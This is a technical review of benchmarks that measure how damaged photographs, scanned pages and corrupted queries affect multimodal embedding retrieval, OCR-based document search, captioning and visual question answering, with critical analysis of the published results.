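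However, the photograph-only search leaves out the gallery captions as well as the question, so this comparison doesn't isolate the question's effect. Chen and colleagues ran a third version that kept the captions and removed only the question. The question clearly hurt CLIP, which scored 70.3% without it and 49.5% with it, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B (81.4% against 64.6%). The harm is not clear for GME-7B, which did slightly worse without the question (65.3% against 68.0%), or for Ops-MM-7B, which fell from 79.1% to 49.8%. These embedders may place a photograph alone in a different region of the embedding space from a photograph with text, which would make it a poor match for captioned items.

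#### Replacing the question with the answer

In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues changed only the text in GME-7B's joint search, replacing questions such as "What flower is this?" with the name of the object, such as "A tulip." This narrowed the joint search's gap behind the photograph-only search from 7.7 points to 0.2. They conclude that the vagueness of the questions causes the gap and that adding text does no harm in itself.

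The test supports that conclusion for this one model, with some reservations. It replaced a question with a statement, so the grammatical form changed along with the content. The result is also surprisingly weak, because a text that gives the answer should help the model do better than it does with the photograph alone, and the model only did equally well. GME-7B seems unable to benefit much from a text even when the text is correct.

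A second test used 69 queries in which the question contained a useful detail, such as a colour or a position. The drag shrank for 14 of the 16 models, by an average of 1.3 points. But Chen and colleagues chose these queries partly because the photograph-only search had failed on them with a reference model, and this selection alone lowers the photograph-only scores and shrinks the drag.

Anyone who runs such a service should therefore compare the joint search with the photograph-only search on real queries before combining the two. A fixed weight may also be the wrong choice. Chen and colleagues propose MOOR, which sets the weights for each query.

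### MLLM embedders against dual encoders

MLLM embedders look both more accurate and more robust than dual encoders on the joint scores. Their clean R@1 averages 66.4%, compared with 53.4% for the dual encoders. Image damage lowers scores by an average of 4.7 points for the MLLM embedders and 7.2 points for the dual encoders.

Much of the difference in robustness between dual encoders and MLLM embedders comes from one model, SigLIP2-SO400M. Its clean R@1 was only 39.8%, and it lost 10.8 points under corruption, the most of the 16 models. The low clean score is suspicious, because the older SigLIP reached 67.0%, and SigLIP-2 was far ahead of CLIP in Maiti and Chowdhury's clothing tests. Without SigLIP2, the dual encoders' average loss is 5.9 points. Ten of the twelve MLLM embedders lost more than BLIP, which lost 4.4 points.

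Averaging the photograph and question equally also puts the dual encoders at a disadvantage, because a vague question gets half the weight. The photograph-only search avoids this problem. There, CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP average 76.6% on clean photographs and 68.0% on damaged ones, while the twelve MLLM embedders average 75.6% and 68.6%. The MLLM embedders' advantage in accuracy disappears, and the difference in robustness shrinks to less than two points.

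The choice of model within each family matters more. On damaged photographs, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B (77.9%) beats SigLIP-SO400M (74.3%), which beats both Ops-MM models. Jina-V4, another MLLM embedder, loses 10.3 points, about as many as CLIP. SnapBench therefore gives no good reason to expect an embedding model to handle damage better just because it is built on a multimodal language model. The models also differ in size, training data and image resolution, so the benchmark cannot show what makes the better ones robust.

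*Fix Before Search* (2026) damaged each query photograph in ten ways and reported that even simple geometric changes, such as tilting the picture, were a substantial problem for retrieval. In SnapBench, geometric changes did the least harm, so its ranking of damage types may not hold generally.

*Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) measured how far an image could be altered before its similarity to the original fell below that of unrelated images. A Qwen model tolerated more blur, noise, occlusion and change of scale than the other methods. AMES, a competing method, did significantly better when the brightness changed or the image was one tile among others. The test used only 50 query images and measured similarity scores, not how often a search would fail.

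### Damage to the photograph and the question together

Chen and colleagues also damaged both parts of the query at once, in six combinations such as compression with a typo or low light with a swapped word. They compared the loss with the sum of the two separate losses. If d_I is the loss from image damage alone, d_T the loss from text damage alone and d_IT the loss from both, the interaction is

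γ_int = d_IT − (d_I + d_T)

Averaged over all models and combinations, damaging the photograph and the question separately caused losses that added up to 6.0 points, while damaging both together caused a loss of 13.6 points. This 7.6-point difference is one of the paper's main findings. It would mean that testing photographs and questions separately seriously underestimates the damage in real use.

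The average interaction of 7.6 points combines very different results. The interaction is above 36 points for both GME models, and excluding them lowers the average to 3.5. At the other extreme, both VLM2Vec models improved when the photograph and the question were damaged together, by 7.8 and 9.6 points. Improvements that large are hard to believe and suggest a problem with the measurement.

A possible cause is that the paper's main results and its breakdown by severity give different clean scores for many of the same models. The next table shows the difference between the two scores beside the reported interaction.

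| Model | Clean R@1, main results | Clean R@1, breakdown | Difference | Reported interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 49.5 | 63.8 | +14.3 | +21.4 |
| BLIP-ITM-L | 57.3 | 64.4 | +7.1 | +7.8 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.0 | 68.1 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 64.6 | 77.8 | +13.2 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 77.5 | +12.0 | +12.5 |
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 79.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
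| VLM2Vec-V2 | 62.5 | 50.4 | −12.1 | −11.7 |
| VLM2Vec-Full | 57.6 | 43.1 | −14.5 | −15.8 |
| GME-2B | 61.8 | 60.4 | −1.4 | +36.3 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 69.8 | +1.8 | +36.5 |

Except for GME, the last two columns are close, as they would be if the separate losses had been measured from the first clean score and the joint loss from the second. For Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, the separate losses add up to 4.1 points, but the reported joint loss is 16.5. A fall of 16.5 points from 77.5% ends at 61.0%. That is only 4.5 points below the other clean score of 65.5%, so the joint loss measured from that score nearly equals the sum of the separate losses.

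Subtracting the difference in clean scores from each interaction leaves an average of 0.4 points for the 14 models other than GME. CLIP still has an excess of about 7 points, and no other model in this group has more than 4. VLM2Vec's apparent improvement also disappears. In one place, the paper describes VLM2Vec encoding a gallery item's image and caption in a single pass, and in another it describes separate vectors that are combined later. The two clean scores may therefore come from different set-ups, but only the raw results could confirm this.

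The results by severity fit the same explanation. The mean interaction was 7.8 points at the mildest corruption, 8.0 at the middle level and 7.1 at the strongest. A real interaction should grow as the photograph gets worse, while a difference between two clean scores adds the same amount at every level.

The GME results need another explanation. In five of the six combinations, GME-7B's R@1 was between 17% and 23%, about the same as with a damaged question and no photograph (18% with typos and 24% with word-level changes). R@1 falls this far even at the mildest level, which combines JPEG compression at quality 50 with a single typo, although neither does much harm alone. In the sixth combination, rotation with "What is this?", GME-7B still reached 62%. The photograph may not have reached the model in the other five runs, which would explain this pattern. Another possibility is that a typo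 stops GME from using a slightly compressed photograph, but that fits poorly with the paper's finding that about 98% of GME's attention went to the image.

Chen and colleagues also report an interaction of 6.2 points on 47 real uploads in which both the photograph and the question were poor. With 47 queries, 6.2 points is about three searches per model. The calculation also requires clean versions of the same uploads, which don't exist for photographs that were blurred when they were taken. In their account of this study, they don't explain where the clean scores came from.

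On this evidence, for most models, adding the loss from damaging the image alone to the loss from damaging the text alone gives a reasonable estimate of the loss from damaging both. Testing both together is still worthwhile because it can expose failures like GME's, whatever their cause.

### Commercial embedding services

All 16 models in SnapBench have published weights. Many companies instead pay for an embedding service from Google, Amazon, Cohere, Voyage or another provider, and there appear to be no published results for these services under controlled image damage.

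Their providers publish scores on standard benchmarks. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported an R@1 of 62.9% for Google's model on COCO text-to-image search, compared with 58.1% for Voyage's and 57.2% for Amazon's. The SnapBench results show that a ranking on clean images may not hold on damaged ones. According to Cohere, its Embed 4 model can handle fuzzy images and badly oriented documents (SiliconANGLE, April 2025), but this is a vendor's description rather than a measurement.

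*Visual Product Search Benchmark* (Govindappa, 2026), the closest thing to an outside test, uses real photographs to compare open models, proprietary multimodal systems and specialised models on product searches. In one of its datasets, models must match 3,624 workshop photographs of 453 screws, clips and other fasteners to the right parts among 200,496 computer-generated images. The photographs vary in lighting, viewpoint, reflections and occlusion, so the task is closer to real use than artificial blur is. But each photograph exists in only one version, so a failed search could be due to bad light, to two screws that differ by a millimetre, or to the difference between a photograph and a rendered image. Govindappa also works for nyris, which sells visual search and whose own models are in the comparison.

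A customer can run the missing test without access to a model's weights, as long as the service returns embeddings. The test requires a few hundred query photographs with known answers, a copy of each with controlled damage, and the same gallery for both sets. The customer can then compute the rankings and compare the clean and damaged results for each query.

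## Finding damaged document pages

People search for a scanned invoice by the words on it. Blur that leaves a dog recognisable in a photograph can make small print unreadable, so document pages need their own tests.

### Reading the page or embedding its picture

The older approach converts each page to text before searching. An optical character recognition (OCR) program locates the text on the page, recognises the characters and puts the pieces in order. The search engine then ranks the texts. It may compare text embeddings or use BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores pages higher when they contain the query's words, especially rare ones.

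Here, damage causes errors when the OCR program reads the page. Blur makes letters look alike, a shadow can hide a whole line, and a crease can scramble the order of the lines. If the program reads "invoice" as "lnvoice", BM25 finds no match for that word, but a text embedding model may still identify the topic from the rest of the sentence. *OCR Hinders RAG*, a 2024 benchmark of OCR errors in retrieval-augmented systems, distinguishes such content errors from formatting noise.

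The newer approach embeds an image of the page without first reading its text. *VisRAG* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) feeds the page to a multimodal language model and averages the model's hidden states into one vector of 2,304 numbers, giving later positions more weight. It embeds the text of the question with the same model and ranks pages by their cosine similarity to the question.

*ColPali* (2024) instead keeps a separate vector of 128 numbers for each of 1,024 patches of the page, and one for each word or word piece in the query. With qᵢ for the vector of query word i and dⱼ for that of patch j, the score is

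score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ·dⱼ

The retriever matches each query word to the most similar patch on the page, then adds up these similarity scores to get the page's score. In the invented example below, someone searches for "March invoice total", and a shadow falls on the date on the correct page.

| Query word | March invoice, clean | March invoice, date in shadow | May invoice, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
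| March | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| invoice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| total | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Score | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The shadow makes the page lose its match for one word, which is enough to put the May invoice first. The same shadow on an empty margin would do little harm, though it would still affect a single vector that averages every part of the page. Matching patches separately gives only partial protection, because the language model mixes information from the other patches into each patch's vector.

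On undamaged pages, patch vectors are much more accurate than a single vector per page. In the *ColPali* experiments, the full model had an NDCG@5 of 81.3, compared with 58.8 for a version that averaged the patches into one vector. Patch vectors also take up far more space, about 257 KB per page against 4.5 KB for VisRAG's single vector. IBM's *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) computes both kinds in one pass.

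Low resolution hurts retrieval only when the scan has less detail than the encoder can use. *PULSAR* (2026) found that page images rendered at 200 to 600 dots per inch (dpi) were no better for retrieval than images at 150 dpi. The encoder's patch grid can limit detail more than the scan does. If 1,024 patches form a 32 × 32 grid, each covers about 7 by 9 millimetres of an A4 page, or a few letters on two lines of print. A version of ColPali with half as many patches scored 24.8 points lower.

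### Distortion-VisRAG

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *RobustVisRAG*, using a new dataset of damaged pages called Distortion-VisRAG. They started from the six test sets Yu and colleagues assembled, which cover scientific figures, charts, plots, infographics, slides and industry documents. Each of the 3,607 questions is a query for the page that answers it. Yu and colleagues had already removed questions that could refer to many pages, such as "Where was the conference held?"

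The *Supplementary Material of RobustVisRAG* (2026) lists 12 synthetic kinds of damage, which closely match the ImageNet-C corruptions other than snow, frost and fog. Every page gets one kind at one of five severities, both chosen at random, so the damage varies across the gallery. The text queries stay intact.

For the photographed part, the researchers printed pages and took pictures of them with a Sony compact camera:

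- **Blur:** a shutter time of a third of a second, with slight hand movement
- **Low light:** exposure turned down by three stops
- **Low resolution:** a wide-angle shot, cropped to the page
- **Shadow:** a hand or an object blocking part of the light
- **Paper damage:** handwritten marks, folds and crumpling

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank within the first ten results (MRR@10), multiplied by 100. "Tuned" models had further training on the undamaged VisRAG training set.

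| Retriever | Searches | Clean | Synthetic damage | Relative drop | Photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | OCR text | 53.3 | 32.8 | 39% | 38.6 |
| BGE-large | OCR text | 59.0 | 37.1 | 37% | 35.2 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | OCR text | 72.4 | 47.7 | 34% | 49.4 |
| MiniCPM, tuned | OCR text | 74.9 | 48.5 | 35% | 52.1 |
| SigLIP | page image | 43.5 | 33.1 | 24% | 15.1 |
| SigLIP, tuned | page image | 71.5 | 57.5 | 20% | 28.5 |
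| ColPali, tuned | page image | 74.6 | 61.2 | 18% | 41.7 |
| VisRAG-Ret, tuned | page image | 77.6 | 66.0 | 15% | 56.5 |
| RobustVisRAG | page image | 80.1 | 73.2 | 9% | 63.8 |

The last row is the team's own model, which also trained on damaged pages.

Page-image retrievers clearly withstand synthetic damage better than OCR-based ones. The most informative comparison is between tuned MiniCPM and VisRAG-Ret, because both build on the same family of language model and trained on the same collection. Their scores are less than three points apart before the damage and more than 17 points apart after it. The four OCR-based retrievers range from a word-matching formula to a model with nearly eight billion parameters, yet all lose between 34% and 39%. This suggests that most of the loss happened during OCR, before retrieval.

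BM25's clean score warrants some caution because Yu and colleagues reported 65.2 on test sets of the same size from the same sources, 12 points more than Chen and colleagues. The two papers' scores for BGE-large, tuned MiniCPM and VisRAG-Ret agree to within half a point, so the difference probably comes from how each team set up BM25.

Patch vectors didn't visibly help in this test, since ColPali, which uses them, lost slightly more than VisRAG-Ret. But the two use different underlying models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping many vectors.

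### The photographed pages

The clean and photographed averages cover different pages, so the difference between them doesn't measure the effect of photographing a page. The clean average covers six sources, while the photographed average covers three: a sample of the scientific figures from ArXivQA, the industry documents from DocVQA, and 3,000 pages from RVL-CDIP, an archive of official documents that is not in the clean test. BM25 scores higher on the photographs than under synthetic damage (38.6 against 32.8), but this doesn't show that a camera does less harm, because the questions and galleries also differ.

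DocVQA allows a closer comparison. It has 591 questions and 741 pages in all three conditions, so the pages are very probably the same.

| Retriever | DocVQA, clean | DocVQA, synthetic | DocVQA, photographed | RVL-CDIP, photographed | ArXivQA, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (OCR) | 70.9 | 45.0 | 56.9 | 30.5 | 28.4 |
| NV-Embed-v2 (OCR) | 73.9 | 52.5 | 65.1 | 37.5 | 45.7 |
| MiniCPM, tuned (OCR) | 79.2 | 55.2 | 68.1 | 40.4 | 47.8 |
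| ColPali, tuned | 78.6 | 70.3 | 48.5 | 15.7 | 60.9 |
| VisRAG-Ret, tuned | 75.2 | 69.0 | 65.4 | 41.7 | 62.3 |

On these documents, page images no longer have an advantage over OCR text. When the pages are photographed, tuned MiniCPM on OCR text loses 14% and VisRAG-Ret loses 13%, and MiniCPM remains ahead. ColPali loses 38%, although it handled the synthetic damage well. This may be because it divides each image into a fixed number of patches, so if the photograph includes some of the desk around the page, fewer patches are left for the print.

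Chen and colleagues conclude that vision-based retrieval is "inherently more stable" under damage. Their results on photographed pages support this only in part. VisRAG-Ret leads tuned MiniCPM by an average of 4.4 points on these pages, but it trails by 2.7 points on DocVQA and leads by only 1.4 on RVL-CDIP. Nearly all of its average lead comes from ArXivQA, a set of scientific figures, where it is 14.5 points ahead. It was already 11 points ahead on the clean versions of those figures.

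### DocDeg

A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory had reached the opposite conclusion nine months earlier in *Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025). The team built a dataset called DocDeg from pages in the US Department of Energy's archive, including papers, technical reports, memos, slides and handwritten notes. Two annotators graded the pages by eye from level 0 to level 3 and dropped those with little content, which left 4,196. Level 0 is a digital original, level 1 a good scan, level 2 a scan with faded text or mild blur, and level 3 a page that is almost illegible.

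Llama 3.3, a language model, wrote ten questions per page, and each system had to find the page each question came from. The page-image system was ColQwen2, a successor to ColPali with the same scoring method. The OCR systems read the page with either Nougat, a model designed for academic papers, or the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, then embedded the text with a 7-billion-parameter model. None of the systems had been trained on DocDeg. The table gives MRR multiplied by 100, first for all pages and then excluding slides.

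| Level | ColQwen2 | Nougat OCR | Llama OCR | ColQwen2, no slides | Nougat OCR, no slides | Llama OCR, no slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, digital | 29.7 | 23.3 | 51.5 | 19.1 | 28.2 | 37.7 |
| 1, good scan | 24.4 | 32.2 | 48.6 | 23.5 | 34.2 | 47.8 |
| 2, imperfect scan | 20.1 | 31.2 | 45.8 | 20.1 | 31.4 | 45.6 |
| 3, almost illegible | 21.0 | 23.0 | 45.2 | 21.0 | 23.0 | 45.2 |
| All | 24.7 | 28.6 | 48.5 | 21.9 | 31.2 | 45.8 |

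Llama OCR performs far better than ColQwen2 at every level of page damage. On the worst pages, it ranked the right page in the top five for 59% of questions, compared with 31% for ColQwen2. Most et al. conclude that OCR generalises better to unfamiliar documents of varying quality.

The table is much weaker evidence about damage because each level contains different pages, and about two thirds of the level-0 questions are about slides. When slides are excluded, both ColQwen2 and Llama OCR do worse on perfect digital pages than on almost illegible ones. Damage cannot explain that, so the kind of document must affect the scores more than its condition does.

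Levels 1 to 3 are all scans, which makes them somewhat easier to compare. Without slides, MRR falls from level 1 to level 3 by 5% for Llama OCR, 11% for ColQwen2 and 33% for Nougat. If these drops reflect damage at all, damage hurts retrieval less with a strong OCR model than with page-image embedding, and much more with a weak OCR model.

The questions may also favour OCR. Llama 3.3 accepts only text, so it must have worked from a transcript, but Most and colleagues don't name the source when they describe this step. If the transcripts came from Llama OCR, the questions could cover only text that system had managed to read. This would raise its scores, especially on level 3.

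### Why the two studies disagree

The OCR engine is the best-supported explanation. Chen and colleagues used PP-OCR, a lightweight program from 2020, while Llama 3.2 is a large multimodal model that can guess unclear words from context. Within DocDeg, replacing Nougat with Llama while keeping the same text embedder raised MRR by 20 points. In *Retrieval or Representation?*, Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) also kept the retriever fixed and changed only the transcription. On ordinary pages in 15 languages, better OCR and word processing raised BM25's top-five accuracy by up to 8.9 points on average.

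Bondarenko and Nikitin's contest entry, *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), shows the same effect on deliberately damaged pages, though it measured question answering and not page search. They re-rendered clean documents as 72-dpi grey JPEGs with a watermark. The share of correct answers fell from 82.5% to 24.4% when Tesseract, a traditional OCR program, read the pages, but only to 75.6% when a 7-billion-parameter multimodal model did.

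Reading pages with a multimodal model doesn't guarantee better retrieval, however. Yu and colleagues trained a small one to transcribe pages, and retrieval from its text scored 69.8, compared with 74.8 from PP-OCR's text.

The difference in model size supports the same conclusion, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the choice of engine. In DocDeg, the reader alone had 90 billion parameters, while Most and colleagues list ColQwen2 at 7 billion. The larger model took about six seconds to read a page, and ColQwen2 took about half a second to embed one.

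Most and colleagues themselves stress fine-tuning. On a DocVQA test set from the ColPali benchmark, whose training data ColQwen2 had seen, the order reversed, with ColQwen2 at an NDCG@5 of 60.3 and both OCR systems at 33.7. They infer that OCR quality made no difference on these pages, which they call noise-free. That inference is doubtful because the two OCR systems have identical scores to four decimal places on all four measures. This is very unlikely for two different engines, and the same transcripts may have been scored twice. *ColPali* also describes the pages as scans, so they may not be noise-free.

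Other results suggest that fine-tuning is only part of the explanation. When the ColPali team trained a version of the model on a separate collection, that version scored only 2.2 points lower. In the VisRAG experiments on clean pages, the page-image model beat a comparable OCR-based model by more without training on the test collections (71.5 against 63.3) than with it (77.9 against 74.8). Page-image models can therefore generalise. But NV-Embed-v2, a bigger text embedder with far more training data, reached 75.2 on OCR text without training on the test collections, so a strong text model can make up for the loss of layout and pictures.

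Distortion-VisRAG and DocDeg also contain different kinds of documents. Four of the six sources in Distortion-VisRAG consist of figures, charts, plots or infographics, where much of the meaning is outside the text. DocDeg without its slides is mostly prose. On pages full of figures, Asenov and colleagues raised BM25's top-five accuracy by up to 31.1 points by transcribing the text better and adding short descriptions of the figures, which plain OCR does not supply.

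Finally, simulated damage can give a different ranking from real damage, as ColPali's results on DocVQA show. Bondarenko and Nikitin's multimodal reader had coped with simulated scans, but when they used it on the contest's real test scans, only 17.6% of the answers were correct. They attribute this to dirtier scans, longer documents and labels that the model could not guess from context.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

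A fair test would use a paired design like SnapBench's, but with damage to the stored pages. *ExtractBench* (2026) pairs 38 documents this way for data extraction, with simulated faults that include fax, photocopier and phone-camera effects. For page search, people should write the questions from the clean pages, so that the questions aren't limited to what an OCR system could read.

The embedding models should also match, as they do in *VisDocAgentBench* (2026), which embeds 2,375 page images with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the OCR text of the same pages with a text-only Qwen3 model of the same size. Either both models should train on the test collection or neither should. The gallery also has to stay the same size, because *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction* (2025) found that ColPali gets worse as the collection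 grows.

With all this held constant, researchers could vary the OCR engine, from Tesseract to a large multimodal model, and report results for prose and figures separately. They could also test whether patch-level matching limits the harm from a shadow or a crease by running a model like IBM's, which produces both a single vector and multiple vectors in the same pass. The damaged copies should include real scans and photographs of the same pages, because simulated damage alone would have made ColPali look far more robust than it was on photographed pages.

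## Retrieval compared with captioning and question answering

Damaged photographs also cause trouble for models that write captions or answer questions. It is unclear whether these models cope better than retrieval models, though they might, because they can fill gaps using language patterns learned in training. When Qiu and colleagues tested BLIP on damaged COCO photographs, captioning looked about as robust as retrieval by one score and far less robust by another.

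### Why the same percentage can mean different things

Random ranking scores almost zero in retrieval, with an RSUM of about 0.6 out of 600 on COCO. In a multiple-choice test, a model can get some answers right by guessing, and the wording of the question often helps. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that models still answered several questions correctly when the pictures were replaced with blank images.

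Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, measured this floor by removing the image. They used two multiple-choice tests: MMBench, which has general questions about pictures, and MMMU-Pro, which has exam-style questions with ten options. They then expressed the damage as a share of what the image contributes:

share of the image's benefit lost = (clean accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

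The table applies this formula to slight glass blur, using averages over nine models.

| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy without the image | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| Loss under slight glass blur | 8.1 points | 5.5 points |
| Relative drop | 9% | 15% |
| Share of the image's benefit lost | 17% | 46% |

The result depends on the choice of floor. *ChEF* (2023) uses random guessing, which is right about 28% of the time on MMBench. With that floor, the loss would be 13%. The formula also becomes unstable when the image contributes little. On MMMU-Pro, the images raise Qwen3-VL-4B's score by only 7.1 points, or 38 of the 532 questions. Its average loss over all types of damage is −7%, which would mean that damage improved its score.

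Removing the guessing floor doesn't make the scores fully comparable. RSUM has a ceiling that hides part of the damage, and the difficulty of retrieval depends on the gallery. Suppose each wrong caption has a 0.1% chance of overtaking the correct one, independently of the others. The correct caption then stays first 99.7% of the time against three wrong captions, as in a four-option question, but only 37% of the time against 1,000.

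Captioning scores depend on wording. CIDEr compares the words and short phrases in a caption with those in captions written by people, and gives rarer phrases more weight. Scores can exceed 100, and BLIP scores 133.3 on clean COCO photographs. If people wrote "A dog sleeps on a sofa", the correct caption "A puppy naps on a couch" would score poorly, below "A cat sleeps on a sofa", which names the wrong animal.

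### BLIP on the same damaged photographs

Qiu and colleagues used the same 17 types of damage for retrieval and captioning, so the two can be compared fairly directly. The table gives BLIP's relative drops on COCO, averaged over the five severities. ROUGE-L is another captioning score, based on the longest sequence of words that two captions share in the same order. The R@1 column is for image-to-text search, and its drops are measured from the nearly clean value of 81.8%.

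| Damage | Retrieval: RSUM | Retrieval: R@1 | Captioning: ROUGE-L | Captioning: CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| Brightness | 1.9% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| JPEG compression | 3.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 8.7% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 24.6% |
| Defocus blur | 9.8% | 16.9% | 15.2% | 31.1% |
| Snow | 16.2% | 28.7% | 12.7% | 28.2% |
| Pixelation | 21.7% | 31.4% | 22.0% | 48.5% |
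| Zoom blur | 43.6% | 62.5% | 32.5% | 65.6% |
| Average of all 17 | 11.5% | 18.2% | 11.9% | 26.0% |

The published average drops for captioning are larger (16.8% for ROUGE-L and 30.1% for CIDEr), but they come from dividing the sum of 17 scores by 18.

Captioning looks more than twice as fragile as retrieval when RSUM is compared with CIDEr, but almost equally fragile when RSUM is compared with ROUGE-L. The retrieval score closest to captioning is image-to-text R@1, because both tasks start from a damaged photograph and are scored on a single output. Its average drop falls between those of CIDEr and ROUGE-L, so these figures don't show that either task is more robust.

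The types of damage that reduce retrieval scores most also tend to reduce captioning scores most. The rank correlation between the RSUM and CIDEr results is 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. This could be because most of the loss occurs in the image encoder, which both tasks need, or because the damage removes evidence that both tasks need.

### Visual reasoning and entailment

Qiu and colleagues also tested visual reasoning, which has two possible answers, and visual entailment, which has three. In visual entailment, the model decides whether a photograph supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither.

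Visual reasoning accuracy drops by 4.4% for TCL, 4.7% for ViLT and 7.3% for BLIP. These figures understate the loss because guessing would be right about half the time. As shares of the accuracy above 50%, the drops are 11%, 14% and 18%.

BLIP's reasoning result may also rest on very few examples. Almost all its scores on damaged photographs are multiples of 1/195, as they would be if BLIP were tested on only 39 of the full test set's 6,967 examples at each of five severity levels. BLIP also scored higher with defocus blur (85.6%) than on clean photographs (83.1%), which is more likely due to chance than to any benefit of blur.

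In visual entailment, guessing would be right about a third of the time. Subtracting that chance score raises ALBEF's drop from 4.5% to 8% and TCL's from 4.3% to 7%. In retrieval on Flickr30K, the source of the entailment photographs, ALBEF lost 8.7% of its RSUM and TCL lost 10.0%. Most of entailment's apparent advantage over retrieval therefore disappears. The rest might disappear too, because some statements are probably easy to judge without the photograph, so a model could score above a third without using it.

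### Newer models that answer questions

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena and colleagues used 49 image operations, 42 at three severities and seven that are either on or off, for 133 settings in total. The conference version covers 15 models from five families, including GPT-5.4-mini. The detailed figures here are for the nine main models in the earlier version, all of which have published weights.

Most slight image damage had little effect on MMBench scores. Depending on the model, 64% to 91% of the low-severity operations lowered the score by at most one point. Even JPEG compression at quality 20 lowered the Qwen and InternVL models' scores by less than a point on average. Strong elastic stretching lowered scores by 23 to 29 points, and the strongest "upsample" setting, a sixfold enlargement, lowered them by 26 to 34.

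The loss from enlargement is puzzling, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. Saxena and colleagues attribute the loss to interpolation, the calculation of new pixels between the old ones. Another possibility is that the program crops the enlarged picture back to its original size. At the strongest setting, cropping would leave only 1/36 of the scene, which would easily explain why the models lost 66% of the image's benefit.

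Flipping the picture horizontally lowered the score by 6.9 points, and flipping it vertically lowered it by 10.3. Part of this loss may be specific to question answering. If the question is which object is on the left, mirroring the photograph reverses the correct answer, so a model that describes the mirrored picture accurately is marked wrong. In a search for the same scene, mirroring usually wouldn't change the correct result.

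In *Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2025) tested one model, LLaVA 1.5, on open questions with short answers. They applied 19 corruptions at five severities to two existing tests, TextVQA and GQA, and called the corrupted versions TextVQA-C and GQA-C. TextVQA requires reading text in photographs, while GQA has questions about objects and how they relate to each other. On uncorrupted images, the model's accuracy was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA.

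Pixelation lowered accuracy on both tests to about 51% at the mildest level and 45% at the strongest, while JPEG compression did little harm. These results broadly match those for retrieval, but the two drops are hard to compare because GQA includes yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it overcast?", which a model can often guess. Usama and colleagues didn't report a baseline without images.

### Why glass blur is harmful here

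Glass blur was one of the two mildest corruptions in the caption retrieval tests, but in *VLM-RobustBench* it was the most harmful low-severity corruption for eight of the nine models on MMBench. Saxena and colleagues suggest that the blur scrambles the patches that vision transformers work with. They didn't test this explanation, and it can't be sufficient, because BLIP also uses patches and lost only 1.8% of its RSUM.

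The two benchmarks also define glass blur differently. Glass blur shuffles pixels and smooths the image. Qiu and colleagues increased the smoothing with severity and also raised the shuffling distance from one pixel to four. Saxena and colleagues list only the smoothing as changing. In their tests, stronger glass blur did less harm. The InternVL models lost an average of 9.8 points at the lowest severity and 7.1 at the highest. If the pixels move equally far at every level, the extra smoothing may hide some of the scrambling, which would make the lowest of the three settings the hardest for a model.

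The averaging effect of shrinking large photographs probably matters here too, and the results from LLaVA 1.5 fit this explanation. With the strongest glass blur, its accuracy was 56% on TextVQA and just under 50% on GQA. If the loss of fine detail were the main problem, TextVQA should have suffered more, because it requires reading text. But TextVQA photographs are typically around 1,000 pixels wide and GQA photographs around 500, and the model shrinks both to 336, so the TextVQA photographs undergo more averaging. However, Usama and colleagues elsewhere list glass blur among the worst corruptions for TextVQA, which doesn't fit the 56%.

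Size can't explain everything either. BLIP shrinks COCO photographs from about 640 pixels to 384, nearly the same ratio as for GQA, yet glass blur hardly affected it. The task may account for the remaining difference, because the general scene is often enough to match a caption, while a question may depend on one small object. Running the same glass blur program on the same photographs for both tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

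### Which task should be more robust?

The main argument that retrieval should withstand image corruption better is that it only has to keep the results in the right order, whereas a captioning model has to produce the right words. The geometry of margins supports this. But multiple-choice question answering has the same advantage, because the right option only has to score higher than the others, and there are usually far fewer options than items in a gallery. The argument therefore favours retrieval over free captioning, but not over a multiple-choice test like MMBench.

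The main argument for models that write text is that a language model can guess from context, for example that a blurred shape on a dinner table is probably a plate. *Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) reports that captioners with a large language model were much more robust than those without one. But its score compares a model's caption for the damaged photograph with the same model's caption for the clean one, so a vague or wrong caption counts as robust if it stays the same.

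Most of the apparent robustness benefit of a large language model in Qiu and colleagues' published averages comes from an error that affects only GRIT and BLIP, which have no such model. Their published drops in ROUGE-L are 14.2% for GRIT and 16.8% for BLIP, but the correct drops are 9.1% and 11.9%. ROUGE-L fell by 8.5% to 11.2% for the three captioners with large language models (MiniGPT-4, BLIP-2 and LLaVA), so GRIT was slightly more robust than BLIP-2 and LLaVA.

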